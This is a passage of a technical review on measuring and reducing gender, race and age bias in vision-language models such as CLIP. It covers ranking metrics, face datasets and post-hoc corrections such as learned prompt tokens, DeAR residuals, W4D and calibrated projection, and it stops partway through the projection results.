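# Reducing gender, race and age bias in trained vision-language models with prompts and model corrections

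## What vision-language models are and how their bias is measured

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model trained on images and text together. Such models sort photographs into categories, find pictures that match a typed query, answer questions about an image, and help turn written descriptions into new pictures. Their training data usually comes from the web, in quantities too large to check by hand, and the models learn its social patterns along with the names of objects. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) used CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, to search a collection of portraits for "a photo of a smart person". The top results were overwhelmingly male, although the query doesn't mention gender. Researchers have found similar skews for race and age, and have developed techniques for reducing all three in models that have already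 been trained.

### How CLIP compares images and texts

Much of this research concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP as two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in one common version). The text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained both encoders on about 400 million images with accompanying text. Each training step takes a batch of image-text pairs and adjusts the encoders so that each image's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. Images and sentences therefore share one embedding space, where those with similar meanings lie close together.

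The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For an image embedding *x* and a text embedding *t* it is

$$\cos(x,t)=\frac{x\cdot t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

that is, the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two lists. It equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed.

The model can be used in two ways without further training. In zero-shot classification, the user writes one description for each class, such as "a photo of a firefighter" and "a photo of a nurse", and the model assigns an image to the class whose description has the highest cosine similarity with the image. In image search, the model ranks many images by their similarity to one text.

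Bias in a model's embeddings affects the similarity scores computed from them. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that in CLIP's text embeddings, "nurse" lies unusually close to "female" and "doctor" to "male". Images also carry associations. On the web, for example, smiling faces appear more often with women than with men. A search for "a photo of a doctor" can therefore rank men higher because of the text embedding, the image embeddings or both.

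Other systems build on such encoders. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists LLaVA and BLIP among the models that join CLIP's image encoder to a language model. An assistant built this way converts an image into vectors, roughly one per patch, and the language model processes them together with the user's question to generate an answer. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use the text encoder, whose embedding of the written description guides image generation. Bias in an encoder can carry over into both kinds of system. An assistant's language model also has associations from its own training, so correcting CLIP's similarity scores does not necessarily correct the assistant.

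### What the skewed associations look like

Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, tested four models for bias about health professions: two versions of CLIP and two of its open-source counterpart, OpenCLIP. They gave each model queries of the form "photo of a dentist" for 33 roles and recorded the gender and race of the 100 highest-ranked faces in FairFace, a racially balanced collection of portraits. Averaged over the four models, 4% of the faces for "nurse" were male, compared with 82% for "cardiologist" and 91% for "ambulance driver". About a third of the faces for "surgeon" were Indian, whereas an even split among seven racial groups would give a seventh.

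Results varied widely across the four models. For "dermatologist", the male share was 78% and 81% in two models, and 24% and 13% in the other two. The average was 49%, but none of the four was close to an even split. For nurses, all four models skewed toward the same gender, and the same was true for ambulance drivers. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even one with nearly the same design.

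Assistants are harder to examine, because they answer in sentences and developers have trained them to avoid stereotypes. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing workers whose gender no viewer could determine, such as faceless or obscured figures. They tested two versions of Qwen-VL, one of LLaVA and one of InternVL. When asked to describe what the person was doing, the Qwen models and InternVL almost always used neutral wording, while LLaVA assigned a gender, usually male, in a minority of answers. The researchers then asked for a one-word guess, male or female. For hairdressers, 92% of whom are women in the United States, the four assistants answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the pictures. Makeup artist was the only occupation that all four mostly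 labelled female. Real photographs of construction workers and nurses gave a similar pattern.

These percentages show which gender an assistant picks when it must guess and no answer is correct, so they do not measure how often it would call a hairdresser "he" in ordinary use. They also show that neutral wording or a refusal to answer can hide an association.

Such skews may come from the training data. Hamidieh and colleagues found that CLIP models returned mostly Middle Eastern men for the word "terrorist", and then found the same stereotypes in a large public dataset that developers use to train CLIP-type models.

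### Correcting a model after training

If bias comes from the training data, the obvious remedy is to train a new model on better data, which Berg and colleagues recommend to anyone who can do it. Most users cannot, because they have neither the original training data nor the computing power. Even for developers who have both, balancing a dataset by gender does not remove every cue that stands in for gender, such as clothing or setting.

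Post-hoc debiasing is the alternative. It reduces bias in a model that someone has already trained, without repeating the original training. Some methods train a small extra component, while others need no training at all. They differ most in where they intervene:

- **The prompt.** A user can add written instructions to the text, or a developer can place learned vectors in front of it, and leave the model itself unchanged.
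- **The embedding.** Once an encoder has produced its list of numbers, a correction can delete or shift the part that tracks gender, race or age.
- **Internal activations.** These are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. A correction can suppress those with links to a protected attribute.
- **The output.** A correction can change similarity scores, or the probabilities of an assistant's next words, just before they take effect.

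The choice of how to reduce a model's bias depends partly on access and on the task. A written instruction works on a commercial system that the user can reach only over the internet, while changing internal activations requires a copy of the model. Methods that adjust a ranking can be used for image search but not for an assistant, which produces text and needs methods that adjust its words.

### Measuring bias in a ranking

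The usual test for image search uses a set of labelled faces and a list of neutral queries, which are texts that should not favour any group. Researchers rank the faces for each query and compare each group's share of the top results with its expected share. Two common scores come from *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), a paper on job-candidate search at LinkedIn.

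MaxSkew@k looks at the first *k* results. If $p_a$ is the share of group *a* among them and $q_a$ is its expected share, then

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_a\,\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

Suppose that 630 of the top 1,000 faces are men and that the expected shares are equal. The skew is ln(0.63/0.5) = 0.23 for men and ln(0.37/0.5) = −0.30 for women. MaxSkew is the larger value, 0.23, and a perfectly balanced result would score 0. Berg and colleagues measured a similar average MaxSkew, 0.233, for gender in one version of CLIP. Because each query contributes its largest skew, queries that over-represent women and queries that over-represent men do not cancel out in the average, and the average does not show which group is over-represented.

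The choice of expected share can change the score a great deal. Berg and colleagues illustrate the metric with equal shares as the target, so the score measures whether the results are balanced. Lian and colleagues use each group's share of the whole image collection, so the score measures whether the model has made the results less balanced than the collection it searched. If 60% of the collection were men, the same 630 men would score ln(0.63/0.6) = 0.05.

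Scores for different attributes are not comparable, because the maximum score depends on the number of groups. If all groups have equal expected shares, a result list that contains only one group scores ln 2 = 0.69 for two genders, ln 7 = 1.95 for seven racial groups and ln 9 = 2.20 for nine age groups. A score of 0.69 means that some group has twice its expected share, which is 100% of the results instead of 50% for gender, 29% instead of 14% for race, and 22% instead of 11% for age.

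Berg and colleagues report a MaxSkew of 0.549 for race and 0.233 for gender, and conclude that racial bias is more than twice as large. But the race score is 28% of its maximum possible value and the gender score is 34%, which reverses the order. Neither calculation shows which bias is worse. The safe use of MaxSkew is to compare one attribute before and after a correction, on the same images and with the same *k*.

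NDKL (normalised discounted cumulative Kullback-Leibler divergence) covers the whole ranking, so it doesn't require choosing *k*. It measures how far the mix of groups departs from the expected mix in the first result, then in the first two, the first three and so on, and averages these departures with more weight on the early ones. Lower is better, but a real ranking never reaches 0 because the first result alone always belongs to a single group. Geyik and colleagues note the drawback that, when the target is equal shares, NDKL has the same value whether men or women are under-represented.

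### Measuring bias in classification

When a model assigns images to classes, the question becomes how its decisions differ between groups. Write *Ŷ* for the predicted class, *Y* for the true class and *G* for the group. The demographic-parity gap for a class *c* is the largest difference between any two groups in how often the model predicts that class:

$$\Delta_{\text{DP}}(c)=\max_{g,g'}\big|P(\hat Y=c\mid G=g)-P(\hat Y=c\mid G=g')\big|$$

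The equal-opportunity gap counts only the images that truly belong to the class:

$$\Delta_{\text{EO}}(c)=\max_{g,g'}\big|P(\hat Y=c\mid Y=c,G=g)-P(\hat Y=c\mid Y=c,G=g')\big|$$

A classifier can fully satisfy equal opportunity and still violate demographic parity. If 20% of the women and 2% of the men in a photo archive have blond hair, a classifier that labels hair color without error has an equal-opportunity gap of 0 and a demographic-parity gap of 18 percentage points. It would have to mislabel people to close the second gap. Demographic parity is therefore a reasonable target where the class should be unrelated to the group, but a poor one where the groups really differ.

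With more than two classes, researchers also have to decide how to combine the gaps. Lian and colleagues tested a large version of CLIP on 18 occupations and found an equal-opportunity gap between men and women of 8.9 points on average and 49.8 points in the worst occupation. A method can reduce the average gap without reducing the worst one.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of class and group where it does worst. In the imaginary archive, a classifier that labeled every man "not blond" would be right for 98% of men but wrong for every blond man, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0.

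These scores all measure a model's outputs, while a linear probe tests what information its embeddings or activations contain. Researchers freeze the model, train a simple classifier on these embeddings or activations to predict an attribute such as gender, and check its accuracy on new images. Marin-Llobet and colleagues trained such a probe on 200 images of people whose gender was visible, and it reached 97% accuracy at an early layer of the network. High accuracy shows that the information is easy to extract, but not that the model uses it unfairly. The model also needs some of this information to find the right pictures for "a photo of a woman". Chance-level accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a more complex classifier might still recover it.

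### The image collections and their labels

Six collections supply most of the test images. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, built the one that researchers use most for neutral queries.

| Collection | Contents | Labels and typical use |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,501 faces, mainly from Flickr | Two genders, seven racial groups, nine age groups; neutral queries |
| UTKFace | About 20,000 cropped faces from older collections and the web | Gender, age and five racial groups, one of them "Others"; a second test for methods trained on FairFace |
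| CelebA | About 200,000 celebrity faces | Gender, age and facial attributes, but not race; often "blond or not blond" |
| FACET | About 32,000 photographs of people, from Meta | Perceived gender, age, skin tone and 52 occupations; classification by occupation |
| Flickr30K | 31,783 everyday photographs with up to five captions each | No gender labels of its own, so researchers infer gender from caption words such as "man" or "girl"; search |
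| COCO | Everyday photographs with five captions each | Perceived gender and skin tone, which other researchers added for a subset; search |

The FairFace images are photographs of real people that Kärkkäinen and Joo collected, mostly under licences that allow reuse. Berg and colleagues mistakenly describe the images as computer-generated and say that this protects privacy.

The scores depend on which image collection is used and on its size. Before any correction, the same version of CLIP scored 0.233 for gender on FairFace and 0.034 on UTKFace. Lian and colleagues filtered COCO down to 1,368 image-caption pairs and measured skew in the top 1,000 results, almost three quarters of the pool. A group's share of those results can be at most 1.368 times its share of the pool, so the score cannot exceed ln(1.368) = 0.31 however biased the model is. Their uncorrected CLIP scored 0.134, which would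 be modest for a large pool but is over 40% of the maximum here.

Age results on FairFace need particular care. The dataset aims for racial balance, and *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) found its age groups uneven after merging the original nine into five. Siddiqui and colleagues merged them into three (under 20, 20 to 49, and 50 or over) and counted a result as balanced if each group made up a third. Their finding that adults dominate nearly every health profession may partly reflect how many adults FairFace contains.

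The labels also do not record how people identify themselves. For FairFace, three crowd workers judged each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted a label when at least two agreed. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and the researchers dropped the image if they could not agree either. The faces that are hardest to classify are therefore the most likely to be missing. The researchers based their racial groups on US census categories, counted Latino as a race, and left out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples. Almost all the tests use two genders. FACET includes people whom annotators saw as non-binary or whose gender they could not determine, but Lian and colleagues left them out to match earlier studies. A low score on these tests does not show whether a model is biased against people outside the categories.

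### Where parity is a disputed goal

Equal shares for each group are a sensible target for a query like "a smart person", since no group fits the description better than another. They are not a sensible target for many other queries, such as Berg and colleagues' example of a "19th century dockworker", for which a mostly male result is historically accurate. Berg and colleagues limit their aim to neutral queries and accept that deciding which associations are legitimate is a moral and political question that cannot be answered with a metric.

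For occupations, the measured bias depends on which gender split is used as the target. Women hold about 87% of nursing jobs in the United States, and the four models that Siddiqui and colleagues tested returned, on average, 96% women for "nurse". Compared with equal shares, that is a skew of ln(0.96/0.5) = 0.65, close to the maximum. Compared with the American workforce, it is ln(0.96/0.87) = 0.10. The results are a mild exaggeration if they should mirror the profession, but a nearly total failure if they should show that anyone can be a nurse. Papers that report reducing occupational bias mostly use equal shares as the target, often without arguing for that choice.

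## Small trained additions: learned prompt tokens and residual corrections

Training a small component alongside a frozen model can bring the results of neutral queries closer to equal shares. The training needs only face images labeled by gender, race or age. In 2022 Berg and colleagues placed such a component in front of the text query. Later researchers corrected the image embedding instead, or trained a range of prompts.

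### Two learned tokens in front of the query

CLIP's text encoder splits a query into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Berg and colleagues inserted two extra lists before the query's lists. These start as the lists CLIP uses for blank padding. Training then adjusts them freely, so they need not correspond to any word. The text and image encoders both stay frozen, so training changes at most a few thousand numbers in a model that can have more than 100 million. One run takes about three hours on a single graphics processor.

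Because the image encoder doesn't change, the operator of an image search can keep the image embeddings already computed. The operator can also leave the learned prompt tokens out of queries such as "a photo of a woman", where the user specifies a gender.

The tokens are trained on ten queries of the form "a photo of a good person". The adjectives come in pairs, such as "smart" and "dumb" or "lawful" and "criminal". For the tests, the researchers added 23 more adjectives, including "honest" and "lazy", and several new sentence patterns, so the results below cover words not used in training. But all of these words describe a person's character, looks or standing, and none is an occupation.

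### The adversarial loss and how it can fail

Training needs a number that falls as the model gets fairer. Berg and colleagues obtained one from a second, much smaller network called the adversary. CLIP computes each face's similarity to each of the ten queries, and the adversary predicts the person's gender from those ten scores alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the scores differ systematically between men and women.

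The adversary's loss is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that it gives to the correct label of face *i*, then over *N* faces

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln \hat p_i$$

An adversary that always assigns 90% probability to the correct label has a loss of 0.11. One that can only assign 50% to each of two labels has a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. Training alternates between adjusting the adversary for ten batches of images to lower this loss and adjusting the tokens for the next ten to raise it. Because the adversary is repeatedly retrained, a change to the tokens that raises the loss only for its current version doesn't help for long.

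The weakness is that any change that makes gender unpredictable raises the adversary's loss, even one that ruins the model. If CLIP gave every image the same score for every query, the adversary could not predict gender from the scores. The model would look perfectly unbiased, but it could no longer tell a dog from a bicycle. Researchers call this a collapse of the embeddings. Two tokens cannot cause a full collapse, because the frozen image encoder still gives different images different embeddings. But they can push the text embeddings of different queries together, or away from the images that match them.

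Berg and colleagues first tried to prevent this with a penalty on the distance between the old and new embeddings, but fine-tuning with that penalty did not reduce bias. What worked was a second loss of the kind OpenAI used to train CLIP in the first place. The researchers put the tokens in front of photo captions, and this contrastive loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{itc}}$, rises when a photograph no longer lies closest to its own caption. Collapsed embeddings would make it very large. The tokens then minimise

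$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{itc}}$$

where λ sets the weight of the second goal, 0.05 in the main experiments. (The paper prints a plus sign before the first term, although its text makes clear that the tokens should maximise the adversary's loss.) The captioned photographs came from the training part of Flickr30K.

### What each loss contributes

To separate the effects of the two losses, the researchers trained tokens with each loss alone and with both. They used the version of CLIP with the largest gender skew of the four they measured, and tested it on FairFace faces held back from training. Recall here is the percentage of Flickr30K test captions for which the right photograph appears among the first five results.

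| Training of the tokens | Gender MaxSkew@1000 | Larger group's share of top 1,000 | NDKL | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tokens (original CLIP) | 0.233 | 63% | 0.104 | 85.9% |
| Adversarial loss only | 0.073 | 54% | 0.021 | 64.2% |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.247 | 64% | 0.104 | 90.6% |
| Both losses | 0.113 | 56% | 0.036 | 88.5% |

The shares in the third column come from the MaxSkew formula, assuming equal expected shares. They are approximate because each score is an average over many queries.

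The adversarial loss alone cut MaxSkew by 69% and NDKL by 80%, but it also reduced recall by a quarter. Using both losses cut MaxSkew by 52% and NDKL by 65%. Recall rose slightly, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, fell by about 1%. CLIP-clip, which deletes the embedding coordinates most closely tied to gender, cut MaxSkew by 48% and reduced recall by 4%.

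The rise in recall makes debiasing look slightly better than it is, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the captions used in the contrastive training. Tokens trained on those captions alone reached 90.6%, so debiasing lowered recall by about two points. ImageNet is a better guide to the overall loss in performance, since the tokens were not trained on it, and the loss there was small.

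Much of the recall lost in the adversarial-only version probably has little to do with debiasing. When Berg and colleagues put two blank tokens in front of the queries without any training, recall dropped from 85.9% to 70.1%, because even blank tokens change what the text encoder computes. If the two effects simply add up, this accounts for about 16 of the 22 points that the adversarial-only tokens lost. With three blank tokens, recall fell to 64.5%, so the researchers settled on two. The contrastive loss therefore also recovers recall lost by inserting tokens.

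### Tests on other faces and on race

To check whether the reduction in bias carries over to other photographs, the researchers trained tokens on FairFace and tested them on UTKFace, and vice versa. Both datasets contain real photographs (the paper mistakenly describes FairFace as artificial), so this does not test transfer from artificial faces to real ones.

| Tokens trained on | Tested on | Change in gender MaxSkew | Change in NDKL |
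|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | FairFace | −69% | −73% |
| FairFace | UTKFace | −37% | +17% |
| UTKFace | UTKFace | −35% | −3% |
| UTKFace | FairFace | −8% | +4% |

Berg and colleagues conclude that debiasing on FairFace appears to generalise better, and they suggest that its larger training set may be the reason. There was little skew to correct on UTKFace, however, which is not clear from the percentages alone. CLIP's MaxSkew there was only 0.034 before any training, so the larger group held about 51.7% of the top 1,000 places. Reducing MaxSkew by 37% lowers that share to 51.1%, or six fewer people. The tokens did not harm the balance of the top 1,000, but this result is weak evidence that they would remove a large skew on unfamiliar photographs.

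The small starting bias may also explain why tokens trained on UTKFace reduced the larger group's share on FairFace only from 63% to 62%. If similarity scores barely differ between men and women, there is little for the adversary to detect or the tokens to learn. Even the 35% reduction on UTKFace itself is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers measured it on the whole collection, including the training images.

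MaxSkew and NDKL can move in opposite directions because they depend on different parts of the ranking. The first thousand results can become more even while the first few dozen, which count most in NDKL, become less so. A user who looks only at the first page might then see a more skewed selection than before. WEAT, an association test from language research, was even less reliable. It gave opposite signs on the two face collections, and small changes in a query's wording could reverse its sign, so the researchers dropped it.

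Berg and colleagues also tested whether tokens trained only on gender changed the results for race. On FairFace, MaxSkew for race fell by 40%, from 0.549 to about 0.33. The most over-represented of the seven racial groups went from roughly 25% of the top results to 20%, where an equal share would be 14%. They find this encouraging because gender labels are more common than race labels.

This may be because the tokens weakened something that gender and racial stereotypes share, such as a general link between some kinds of face and words of praise. Or the tokens may have blurred the queries. A query that has lost part of its meaning ranks faces less consistently, which can lower every skew at once. This second explanation is a serious possibility because the transfer tests appear to have used the adversarial-only tokens, since the 69% reduction on FairFace matches that version, and it lost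 a quarter of its recall. The transfer figures may not apply to the jointly trained tokens, which reduced MaxSkew by 52% and are the ones worth using.

### DeAR: a correction to the image embedding

Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, moved the correction from the text to the images. Their method, whose name stands for Debiasing with Additive Residuals, computes a correction from each image embedding *x* and adds it back:

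$$\bar{x}=x+R(x)$$

The function *R* is a single linear layer. For embeddings of 512 numbers, it has about 262,000 trainable weights, many more than two tokens have but far fewer than CLIP has. The layer works on finished embeddings, so the operator of an existing image search can apply it without processing the photographs again.

DeAR is based on the assumption that an image embedding is the sum of a part that carries the protected attribute and a part that does not. To support this, Seth and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of images, each with one woman and one man, and fitted a linear function from the difference between the two image embeddings to the difference between the embeddings of "photo of a woman" and "photo of a man". The error on new pairs was below one in a million. This is weak evidence, because the target is the same for every pair and a linear function with a constant term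 could match it perfectly whatever the images showed. The case for DeAR therefore has to rest on its effect on search results.

Training takes two stages. First, a classifier learns to predict race, gender and age from the embeddings of FairFace's 86,700 training images. The researchers then freeze the classifier and train *R* with three losses:

- **Reconstruction.** This loss is the distance between the corrected and original embeddings. It keeps the correction small, so that images still match their descriptions.
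- **Misclassification.** As in the method of Berg and colleagues, training raises the classifier's cross-entropy.
- **Confidence.** Training also lowers the highest probability that the classifier gives to any label.

The confidence loss addresses a flaw in the misclassification loss. A classifier that labels every woman "male" and every man "female" with 99% confidence has a high cross-entropy, but reversing its answers recovers gender perfectly. Seth and colleagues found that training on misclassification alone did flip labels in this way. The confidence loss instead makes the classifier's predictions uncertain by pushing the highest probability down towards 50%, or towards a seventh for FairFace's racial groups.

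Freezing the classifier simplifies training, but it means *R* is trained against only one fixed classifier, whereas the adversary in the earlier method kept adapting. The embedding may still contain information that this classifier cannot use but a newly trained linear probe could detect. The researchers' plots show more overlap between groups after correction, but points that overlap in two dimensions can still be easy to separate in 512.

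Seth and colleagues tested the method on FairFace and on their own collection, PATA (Protected Attribute Tag Association). PATA has 4,934 photographs from the web, grouped into 24 kinds of scene, with flattering and unflattering captions for each. A full scene might show whether a caption such as "photo of a law-abiding citizen" fits, which a cropped face cannot. The table gives MaxSkew for CLIP before and after correction, in the top 1,000 results for FairFace and the top 100 for PATA. Each group's expected share is its share of the collection.

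| Attribute | Captions | FairFace | PATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Positive | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.10 |
| Gender | Negative | 0.36 → 0.14 | 0.25 → 0.23 |
| Race | Positive | 0.55 → 0.40 | 0.26 → 0.23 |
| Race | Negative | 0.84 → 0.62 | 0.69 → 0.64 |
| Age | Positive | 0.48 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.08 |
| Age | Negative | 0.71 → 0.38 | 0.16 → 0.12 |

All twelve scores improved, falling by 26% to 71% on FairFace but only 7% to 25% on PATA. *R* was trained on FairFace's cropped faces, so PATA tests it on unfamiliar images. The reductions on PATA are smaller partly because several scores were already low. That doesn't explain the result for race with negative captions, where the most over-represented group went from about 2.0 to 1.9 times its expected share.

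MaxSkew also does not measure how the least represented group is affected. Seth and colleagues report MinSkew, which is the same logarithm for that group and becomes more negative as the group disappears from the results. With negative captions on FairFace, MinSkew improved from −7.71 to −0.22 for gender but worsened from −5.12 to −6.28 for race. One face among 1,000 would give about −5, so an average of −6.28 means that a racial group was missing from the results for at least some captions.

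The correction can also overshoot. On FLAVA, another vision-language model, it raised MaxSkew for race with positive captions from 0.31 to 0.37, measured over all FairFace images above a similarity threshold. The favoured group changed from Middle Eastern to East Asian. The researchers attribute this to excessive optimisation and suggest a lower weight for race in the misclassification loss. Each new model may therefore need its own tuning. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024), which proposes a competing method, also criticises DeAR as sensitive to its learning rate and loss weights.

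The correction reduced accuracy moderately. CLIP's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.8% on ImageNet and from 62.9% to 60.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Its largest drop was from 43.8% to 39.6% on FER2013, a test of recognising facial expressions. A correction that learns from faces may well disturb other information about faces, although the average drop on that test across five models was only 1.7 points.

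Correcting all three attributes together preserved accuracy much better than correcting them separately. When Seth and colleagues trained a separate correction for each attribute and applied them one after another, race skew was about the same as with joint training (0.161 against 0.167), but ImageNet accuracy dropped to 44.4%. Each extra correction moved the embeddings further out of alignment with the text encoder.

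### Attributes with many groups

Results for gender do not always carry over to attributes with more than two groups. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, provide a striking example. Their method briefly retrains one of CLIP's encoders for each query and represents every group by the average embedding of its members. With averages computed from UTKFace, it gave these MaxSkew scores:

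| Attribute | UTKFace | FairFace | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.114 → 0.051 | 0.218 → 0.080 | 0.478 → 0.053 |
| Age | 0.421 → 0.151 | 0.657 → 0.641 | 0.744 → 0.742 |

On the collection used to compute the averages, age bias fell by a larger percentage than gender bias. On the other two collections, the reduction in gender bias persisted, but the reduction in age bias almost disappeared. The number of groups may not be the only cause, since the collections also record age differently.

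Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Debiasing with Probabilistic Prompts via Wasserstein Distance in Vision-Language Models*, offer an explanation for weak results like these. They argue that most corrections move a query to a single better point, which cannot capture how several groups are distributed in the embedding space. Their method, W4D, represents the query and each group as clouds of points and compares whole clouds.

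Groups with the same average embedding can still rank differently in a search. Suppose that embeddings are positions on a line and the query is at 0. All the images of group A are also at 0, while half of group B's are at −1 and half at +1. Both groups have an average of 0, so a method that compares only averages would correct nothing, but a search would return every image from A before any from B. With seven racial groups, such a method can miss many more differences in spread and shape than with two genders.

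The measure that W4D uses, the Wasserstein distance, does register such differences. In its simplest form it is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must travel to turn it into the other. In the example it is 0 between the query and group A, and 1 between the query and group B. If μ is the cloud of adjusted query embeddings, μ_a the cloud for group *a* and μ_Q the original query's cloud, the goal is

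$$\min_{\mu}\ \operatorname{Var}_a\, W_p(\mu,\mu_a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad W_p(\mu,\mu_Q)\le\varepsilon$$

The variance is zero when the query is equally far from every group, whether there are two groups or seven. The condition on the right limits how far the query can move from its original meaning. The subscript *p* sets how heavily long moves count.

W4D produces a cloud from one query by learning a probability distribution over small changes to the prompt. It is trained once, then draws several changes from the distribution for each user query, without changing CLIP. As with the two learned tokens, fairness is only one part of the training objective. A second loss pulls queries towards images that fit the concept and away from images that do not, and a third keeps the change to the query out of the directions that encode the protected attribute.

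Wang and colleagues tested W4D on FairFace, UTKFace, CelebA and FACET with two sizes of CLIP. For searches with negative descriptions, it had the lowest MaxSkew of the methods compared for both race and gender. In classification, its performance on its worst group remained competitive with that of the other methods. The comparison included DeAR and four other corrections but not the most similar method, the learned tokens of Berg and colleagues, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using a distribution of prompts instead of a single prompt.

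The trade-off between fairness and accuracy also remains. Giving more weight to matching images with concepts improved accuracy but could slightly increase bias. Giving more weight to avoiding the protected directions lowered MaxSkew but modestly reduced accuracy. Drawing more prompt changes per query made the results steadier. The tests covered only gender, race and skin tone, so it is still unclear whether W4D would help with age, where Han and colleagues' method failed to transfer.

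## Removing gender, race and age directions found with prompts

The corrections in the previous section rely on photographs of faces with labels for gender, race or age. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) uses no images, labels or training. In CLIP's shared embedding space, the embedding of a sentence such as "a photo of a woman" gives some indication of which direction represents gender. The method computes directions from sentences like this one and removes them from the embedding of a query or class description. This takes only a little matrix algebra and does not change the image embeddings.

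### From prompts to a projection

The method starts by describing the attribute in words. To test it on celebrity photographs, Chuang and colleagues described gender with three prompts for men, using the words "male", "male celebrity" and "man", and three matching prompts for women.

The embeddings of such prompts can show a gender bias before any photograph is involved. The description of the class "blond hair" had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the female prompts and 0.77 with the male ones. The description of "dark hair" was closer to the male prompts, with a similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for the female ones.

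To remove the lean, the researchers put the attribute embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix *A* and compute

$$P_0=I-A(A^{T}A)^{-1}A^{T}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. For a query embedding *z*, the product $A(A^{T}A)^{-1}A^{T}z$ is the closest match to *z* that any weighted sum of the attribute prompts can produce. $P_0z$ is what remains of *z* after subtracting that match, and it is perpendicular to every attribute prompt. The inverse in the middle prevents double counting where prompts overlap, as "male" and "man" do. This is an orthogonal projection, a technique that researchers had earlier used to remove gender from the embeddings of single words.

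The projection also applies to queries that are meant to specify a gender. "A photo of a woman" is a column of *A*, so the projection turns it into a list of zeros, which matches no image better than any other. *SANER* (2024), which proposes a competing method, lists this loss of explicitly requested information among the main drawbacks of projection. Anyone using the projection for image search therefore has to switch it off for such queries.

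### Calibrating the projection with pairs

A few short prompts describe an attribute imperfectly. The change in the embedding from "man" to "woman", for example, need not match the change from "male doctor" to "female doctor". Chuang and colleagues therefore add pairs of prompts that name the same class but different groups, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If a correction removes gender and nothing else, the two should end up with almost the same embedding. The calibrated matrix *P* minimises

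$$\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2$$

Here *S* is the set of pairs, and $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the embeddings of the two prompts in a pair. The term on the left keeps *P* close to the original projection. The sum penalises any distance that remains between the members of a pair, and λ sets its weight. The problem has an exact solution, so no iterative training is necessary:

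$$P^{*}=P_0\,(I+\lambda C)^{-1},\qquad C=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}d_{ij}\,d_{ij}^{T}$$

where $d_{ij}=z_i-z_j$ is the difference between the two embeddings in a pair.

The inverse $(I+\lambda C)^{-1}$, called the calibration matrix, acts on the query before $P_0$ does. It shrinks the query along the directions in which the pairs differ and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. With a single pair whose members lie a distance δ apart, it multiplies the query's component along their difference by 1/(1 + λδ²). Chuang and colleagues set λ to 1,000 for classification and search, so at a distance of 0.5 the matrix nearly deletes the component, leaving 1/251 of it. With many pairs, the query shrinks more along a direction in which most of them differ than along one in which only a single pair does.

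Chuang and colleagues prove that the same calibration matrix also solves a second problem, finding the embedding that stays closest to the original query while being about equally similar to "male doctor" and "female doctor". The calibration therefore evens out a query's similarity to the prompts in each pair, but image search depends on the query's similarity to photographs.

### Why projection alone was not enough

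The researchers tested the method on CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from dark hair and the groups are the four combinations of hair color and gender. ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 are versions of CLIP with different image encoders, and ViT-L/14 is the larger. All figures are percentages.

| Correction | ResNet-50, worst group | ResNet-50, average | ViT-L/14, worst group | ViT-L/14, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
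| None | 75.9 | 82.3 | 72.8 | 87.6 |
| Projection alone | 61.4 | 86.4 | 71.1 | 87.0 |
| Projection and calibration | 82.2 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 86.2 |

With ResNet-50, projection alone raised average accuracy but made accuracy on the worst group much lower. Adding calibration raised worst-group accuracy above its level before projection. Calibration used only two pairs of prompts, one for male and female celebrities with dark hair and one for male and female celebrities with blond hair.

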